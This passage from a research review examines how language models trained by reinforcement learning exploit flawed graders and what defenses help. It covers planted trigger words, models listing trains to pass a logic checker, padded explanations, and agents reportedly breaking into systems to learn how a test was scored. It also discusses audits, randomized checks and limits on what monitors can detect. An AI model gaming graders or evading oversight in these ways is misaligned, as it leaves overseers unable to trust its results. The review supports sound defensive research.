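| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
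| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mainly delayed learning, although OLMo still finished well behind when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

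Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker accepted approximate answers, by about step 50 nearly every response passed. The false-positive rate was then almost 1 and J almost 0, so the model stopped improving. Rewarding the word "Certainly" led to a similar plateau. The policies started their responses with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, but they had little left to gain from getting more answers right.

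Rewarding the word "python" destroyed performance instead. The models could have added the word to correct solutions without losing accuracy, but they learned the behavior that came with it, writing Python-like code and then making up its output. In one example, the model answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as

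C(t) = the average true advantage of the responses that contain trigger t

The true advantage is the usual group-relative score, calculated from true rewards. For example, if two of four responses are correct, those two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A word that appears only in the two correct responses has a conditional advantage of +1, and a word that appears in one correct and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.

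They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, with a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
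| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers led to a plateau, whether common or rare. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse only if they were common enough at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem, but with "let me verify", it learned to solve the problems and didn't use the phrase.

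The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It therefore gave fewer false positives than a checker that accepted both, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models toward overestimating or underestimating.

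A grader's error has no effect on training if the policy never produces an output that triggers it. When the researchers repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the model never wrote the word and learned as well as it did with a correct checker. The main results held over three repetitions and for a 32-billion-parameter model, though always on the same arithmetic task.

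### A logic checker that accepted lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a grading error that nobody had planted. They showed language models a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A deterministic checker tested whether the rule gave the right direction for each train in the set. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a general rule.

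To catch this, Helff and colleagues graded each answer again after renaming the trains. A real rule still works under the new names, but a list fails. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, passed with a list on 368 of 1,000 tasks, including 184 of the 250 hardest. The larger GPT-5 did so on only four. GPT-5 mini produced more than 80 such answers at its highest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and none at the lowest. Over 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the tasks, which suggests that models use the shortcut when they can't find the rule.

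None of the models without RLVR used lists. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Of the three open models known to have been through RLVR, two didn't use lists, and the third, which had more of this training, used them 13 times.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against the original checker for about 500 steps. The verifier reward and the true reward rose together until about step 250. The true reward then leveled off while the verifier reward kept climbing, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The gap did not appear when they trained the same model against a checker that renamed the trains.

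The original checker had no noise and always correctly identified whether the labels matched. It failed because matching labels can come from a list as well as from a rule.

### Padding compared with noise

Arunkumar and colleagues compared a hackable grader with noisy ones on the same task. Their policy explained access-control decisions, and a program could calculate exactly which factors mattered to each decision, so they knew the true reward of every explanation. The true reward averaged 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

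| Grader | True reward after training | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0% |
| Ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 | 21% |
| 5% random errors | 0.821 | 4% |
| 15% random errors | 0.678, 0.648 | 14% |
| 30% random errors | 0.641 | 31% |

In its first run, the grader that ignored padding gave the trained policy an average of 0.940, although the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The paper says that noise only "dilutes" learning. That fits the run with 5% errors, but the runs with more noise ended below their starting point, about level with the hacked runs.

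One reason is that the noise was heavier than a 15% error rate suggests. For each of ten factors, the grader had a 15% chance of misreading whether the explanation cited it, so it misread about 80% of explanations in some way. Part of the error was also systematic, because in the runs with 15% and 30% errors the grader scored explanations about 0.15 to 0.20 too low on average. The optimizer mattered too, since an earlier version that didn't limit the size of each update fell to 0.083 with 15% errors.

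Even so, noise and padding caused different kinds of failure. With the grader that ignored padding, the policies learned to cite more factors, from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The policies under noise ended at about four or five. A developer would also have noticed the noisy runs going badly because their scores were low, whereas the hacked runs looked almost perfect.

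Some systematic errors were harmless. A grader missing one access rule scored explanations far too low, but it usually ranked them correctly, and the true reward reached 0.875 and 0.840. A grader that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision failed because it passed nearly every response, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The true reward ended at 0.714.

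Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could largely predict the type of failure from tests of the grader and a short trial run. The main signs were how often the grader preferred the worse explanation and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. For the same amount of misranking, graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

The size of the damage is less certain. In ten further runs with different software and models, the grader that ignored padding always led to a lower true reward than the exact grader did, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. All the policies were small, with about 4 billion parameters.

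### Structure and error rate across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a similar pattern in other experiments. In one, a policy learned that a language-model judge accepted responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A third study used incomplete software tests that accepted some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't spread over 800 steps, and they had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems.

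The survey concludes from results like these that an error's structure matters more than its rate. The rate still affects how much performance is lost. In one study with a fixed training budget, random errors alone reduced scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

This conclusion is partly true by definition. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so we should expect policies to exploit such errors. The idea is more useful if developers can identify these errors before training. Arunkumar and colleagues' tests and conditional advantage are attempts to do this, but each comes from a narrow set of tasks. The survey's distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, so the two sources are not entirely independent evidence.

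The evidence is narrow in other ways. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several important results come from single runs. The survey found no training studies of graders for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools.

Larger models may be better at finding a grader's errors, and may look for them deliberately rather than by trial and error. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

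## Adding noise, audits or varied checks to a flawed fixed grader

An operator may have to use a grader with undiscovered errors. Adding randomness could make those errors less rewarding to exploit, but could also make good work harder to tell from bad. Egashira and colleagues tested this by repeating their planted-error experiments with triggers that worked only part of the time.

### Triggers that pay only part of the time

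The trigger "python" destroyed the models' performance when the checker always accepted wrong answers with it. In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues lowered the acceptance rate to 80% or 50%. At 80%, "python" still delayed training substantially but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's true reward fell at first, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below the level of clean training. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. Triggers that had caused a plateau, such as "Certainly", also did less harm when the checker rewarded them less often.

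Egashira and colleagues don't derive these results, but a short calculation, which is not theirs, can explain them. Suppose the checker accepts all correct answers, and accepts a wrong answer containing the trigger with probability p. If responses with the trigger are correct with probability c, they earn an average reward of

c + (1 − c)p

An honest response, meaning one without the trigger, earns s on average, where s is its chance of being correct.

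If the trigger ruins the answer, as "python" did, c is close to 0 and the trigger earns about p, so honest answers earn more once s exceeds p. With a correct checker, s rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 during training, so it could pass 0.5 fairly early but 0.8 only late. Even after clean training, Qwen solved only 85.6% of new problems, which fits its long delay when the trigger was rewarded 80% of the time.

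The calculation doesn't guarantee that honest answers will prevail. At the start, s is 0.2, so even a trigger that is rewarded half the time yields more than honest work. The outcome depends on whether honest answers improve before the trigger spreads. The word "python" was probably rare at first, which would have left time for honest answers to improve.

If the trigger leaves the work intact, c equals s, and adding the trigger raises the average reward by (1 − s)p. Unless the model is already perfect, "Certainly" therefore increases reward however rarely it works. But even when every response contains the trigger, a correct answer still earns 1 − p more on average than a wrong one, which also explains how Qwen could recover from "python" at 80%.

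| How often the trigger pays | When honest answers beat ruined ones | Extra reward for a correct answer if every response has the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | 0 |
| 80% | Above 80% success | 0.2 |
| 50% | Above 50% success | 0.5 |

### Noise in every verdict

In this experiment, the randomness affected only the checker's error, and correct answers still passed every time. Ordinary noise would affect correct answers too. Suppose an operator takes the checker that always accepts "python" and reverses a random fifth of its verdicts. Responses with the trigger again pass 80% of the time, but now correct answers do too, and other wrong answers pass 20% of the time. If a fraction s of honest responses are correct, they earn 0.2 + 0.6s on average. This is at most 0.8, so honest responses can never earn more than responses with the trigger.

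More generally, reversing a share e of all verdicts changes an average reward of v into e + (1 − 2e)v. If e is below one half, the response that earned most before still earns most.

In strategic classification, a random rule deters manipulation by making the gain smaller than what the manipulator gives up. A language model faces no direct penalty for writing an extra word, but if the word ruins its work, the model loses the reward that honest answers would have earned. That loss makes a 50% chance too low to make writing "python" worthwhile, whereas writing "Certainly" causes no such loss.

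Developers can penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, ideal training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), as in RLHF, where r is now the response's average reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that on a hard problem, one response in 1,000 is correct, one in 1,000 is wrong but contains a trigger, and the rest are wrong and have no trigger. With β = 10, training leads to the following shares.

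| Grader | Correct | Wrong, with trigger | Wrong, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the trigger | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Accepts the trigger half the time | 95% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Always accepts the trigger, with 25% of all verdicts reversed | 11% | 11% | 77% |

Both kinds of randomness halve the reward for using the trigger, but reversing verdicts at random also halves the reward for answering correctly.

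The penalty has the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that it limits how far the policy can move but not in which direction. If the grader accepts 20% of responses at the start, a penalty as weak as the one in the table gives no useful limit on how common accepted errors can become. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing that the share of accepted errors changes by no more than 10 percentage points would take a penalty 400 times as strong, which would also prevent the share of correct answers from rising by more than 10 points.

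An operator who doesn't know that "python" is a trigger, and so can't remove the error, can send a random share of responses to a second grader without the same flaw. If the second grader is always right and receives half of the responses, the trigger earns reward exactly half the time, as in the experiment. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a correct grader some of the time than for adding noise to a flawed one.

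### Protecting a test set from repeated use

Adding noise is better established as a way to protect test sets. A fixed set of test questions is a deterministic grader whose systematic errors come from the particular questions it contains. Someone who submits many versions can learn to exploit those errors.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competitions in which participants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random sets of guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6% on average. The majority vote would score about 61%, because it combines the small amount of information in each score. On new labels, it would be right only half the time.

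An analyst can also overfit a fixed test set by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 features, none related to the label. The analyst selected 500 features that seemed useful in both the training data and a separate test set, then measured accuracy on that same test set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although no method could truly do better than 50%.

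The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the test set. If the training and test scores are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it reports the test score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the analyst's accuracy. When 20 of the features were made useful for prediction, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

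The noise would not be enough without the budget, because an analyst could ask the same question many times and average the answers.

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, protects the test set without adding noise. It reports a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is 5 percentage points, a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however many times they submit. This limits how much they can learn from the leaderboard, and therefore how many different submissions it could lead them to make. If the test set is large enough, the scores of all those submissions will be accurate.

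With an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the largest possible error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. This guarantee is loose for small test sets, and with 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions it still allows an error of more than 20 percentage points. But in Blum and Hardt's simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition and got nearly the same ranking as the organizers, although the participants had done little overfitting.

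A participant can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data.

Dwork and colleagues also have a method without noise, called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the test set and stops after a fixed number of failures. With 1,000 questions and at most three failures, there are about 167 million possible records of answers, compared with about 10^301 if failures are unlimited. They prove that choosing questions based on earlier answers can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most the number of possible records.

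Limiting how much the answers reveal therefore protects the test set, and noise is one way to do this. Dwork and colleagues define a measure of how much the answers can reveal, and it covers both of their methods, Thresholdout and SparseValidate. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites a related result by Russo and Zou, who also derive protection from a limit on information. Thresholdout can report a corrected score, while SparseValidate can handle kinds of questions for which Thresholdout's noise doesn't protect the test set.

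Neither method fixes a grader whose flaw affects every set of questions. A checker that accepts any answer containing "python" will do the same on a fresh test set. These methods also suit leaderboards and final evaluations better than training, because a policy learns from thousands of grades and withholding most of them would remove most of what it could learn from.

### Switching to a correct grader during training

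Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct checker for some training steps and a flawed one for the rest. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct checker in one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, this only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the correct checker in every second step prevented it.

At 256 responses per step, these schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 correct gradings over a full run. That may be affordable for arithmetic, but it would be expensive if an expert had to grade each response.

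In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker then accepted almost everything, so nearly all further learning came from the steps with the correct checker.

The result for "python" at 50% was better when the randomness applied to individual responses. The trigger earned reward half the time, just as if a correct checker had graded a random half of the responses, and the models didn't exploit it. This may be because each response competes with others in the same step. Honest answers can beat the trigger if a correct checker grades some of those responses, but not if the flawed checker grades them all. Spreading correct gradings across every step may therefore work better than concentrating them in a few, although the experiments were not designed to compare the two.

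### What the grader's verdicts can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting a grader's flaw from the training records if it relies only on the flawed grader's verdicts. Detecting flaws from those records would be cheaper than paying for correct gradings.

Suppose the grader accepts two answers to a problem, and only one is correct. If the other answer were the correct one, the grader would still accept both. The policy would receive the same rewards and change in the same way, so the training record would be identical. A monitor that uses only this record must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

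For the same reason, a monitor can't reliably tell whether any accepted answers are wrong. It will raise an alarm as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong. A training method that uses only this record also can't guarantee that it will reduce errors without reducing correct answers, because an adjustment that helps in one case does harm in the other.

Randomizing the monitor or the training method doesn't help. The random draws don't depend on which answer is correct, so they provide no information about it.

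The proofs assume a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, but allowing false negatives would only add to the uncertainty. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible case, but it doesn't rule out success in a particular one. For example, if a model answers a mathematics problem with "{" and the grader accepts it, a person knows the answer is wrong because they understand the task, which the verdicts alone would not tell them.

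### Auditing a sample of accepted work

An audit supplies the missing information about whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues tested audits on a very small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

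Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when audits covered every accepted response during training, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them.

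The method adjusts parameters to make the errors found by audits less likely, after removing any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in the acceptance rate. If accepted errors then become rarer, correct answers must become more common. Removing that part matters because the same parameters influence both correct answers and errors. In simpler simulations without this step, audits initially reduced both.

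Auditing a quarter of the responses can work because the method gives each error it finds four times the weight. The same arithmetic applies to a simpler scheme that fines the policy for errors. Suppose audits cover a share *a* of accepted responses, and an error that an audit catches earns −F instead of 1. An accepted error then earns (1 − *a*) − *a*F on average, which is no better than the zero for a rejected answer if

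F ≥ (1 − *a*) / *a*

The penalty must be at least 3 if audits cover 25% of responses, 9 if they cover 10% and 99 if they cover 1%. A penalty this large would remove the gain even from a trigger like "Certainly", whereas making the trigger work less often would only reduce the gain.

Rare audits with large penalties have drawbacks, however. If one in 1,000 accepted responses contains a certain error, auditing 1% of them will catch it only about once per 100,000 accepted responses, so training will get occasional large corrections instead of a steady signal. Large penalties would also make a mistaken audit much more damaging.

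Moya and colleagues' strongest guarantee requires the audits to cover every error the policy makes, although partial coverage can work if the errors that audits find resemble the ones they miss. In another simulation, they audited the same set of responses throughout training, and errors remained common when the set was small. Choosing responses at random during training leaves none permanently exempt from audits, provided that every accepted response has some chance of being chosen.

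Random selection isn't always the best use of a limited budget. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that trained on their own majority answers. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. Similarly, inspectors in Gujarat found more extreme polluters when they chose which factories to visit than when the factories were selected at random.

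An audit also needs a reliable standard of correctness. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one rule from their access-control program to imitate an outdated copy, the program wrongly decided about 10% of the 124,416 possible cases.

### Repairing known errors

Once an operator finds an error in a grader, fixing it is often cheaper than continuing to audit for it. Gupta and Joshi report that one team spent $3.60 on an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable graders. In another study, stronger protection for the graders of AI agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the tasks.

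Repairing a grader doesn't necessarily fix errors that nobody has found. One team retrained language-model judges on symbols that had fooled them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges on two sets of problems. But a new search found other symbols that fooled the repaired judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

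Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Each covered one task or a few models, so there is little evidence about which defenses would work for other tasks or models.

### Checking answers on altered copies

An operator can sometimes catch a class of errors without knowing the right answers. Helff and colleagues did this by renaming the trains in their puzzles, which exposed answers that merely listed the eastbound trains by name.

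The check also caught lists that looked like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote what appeared to be a general condition for eastbound trains, but it only named particular cars. A person skimming the answer might have missed this. Renaming exposes such lists without access to the model's reasoning, and it needs only a program that can change the names and rerun the checker.

Choosing the new names at random can help, because a model in training might learn a fixed set of new names and list those instead. Suppose there are ten eastbound and ten westbound trains, and the checker shuffles their names at random for each answer. A list of the original eastbound trains would be right in only one of 184,756 shuffles on average, while a general rule would pass every time. Reversing verdicts at random would hurt the general rule as well as the list.

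Helff and colleagues did not need a separate correct grader during training to prevent the shortcut, but they tested the method on only one kind of puzzle and trained only a 7-billion-parameter model. Each training run took about 48 hours on 64 processors, so repeating the experiment across many tasks would take a lot of computing.

The operator must also know which details shouldn't matter. Renaming the trains doesn't change their colors or lengths, so it can't expose a rule that fits only by coincidence, such as one based on color when the real pattern depends on length. Testing the rule on new trains could expose it. Neither new names nor new problems would help with a checker that accepts any response containing "python", since a model can write the word whatever the problem is.
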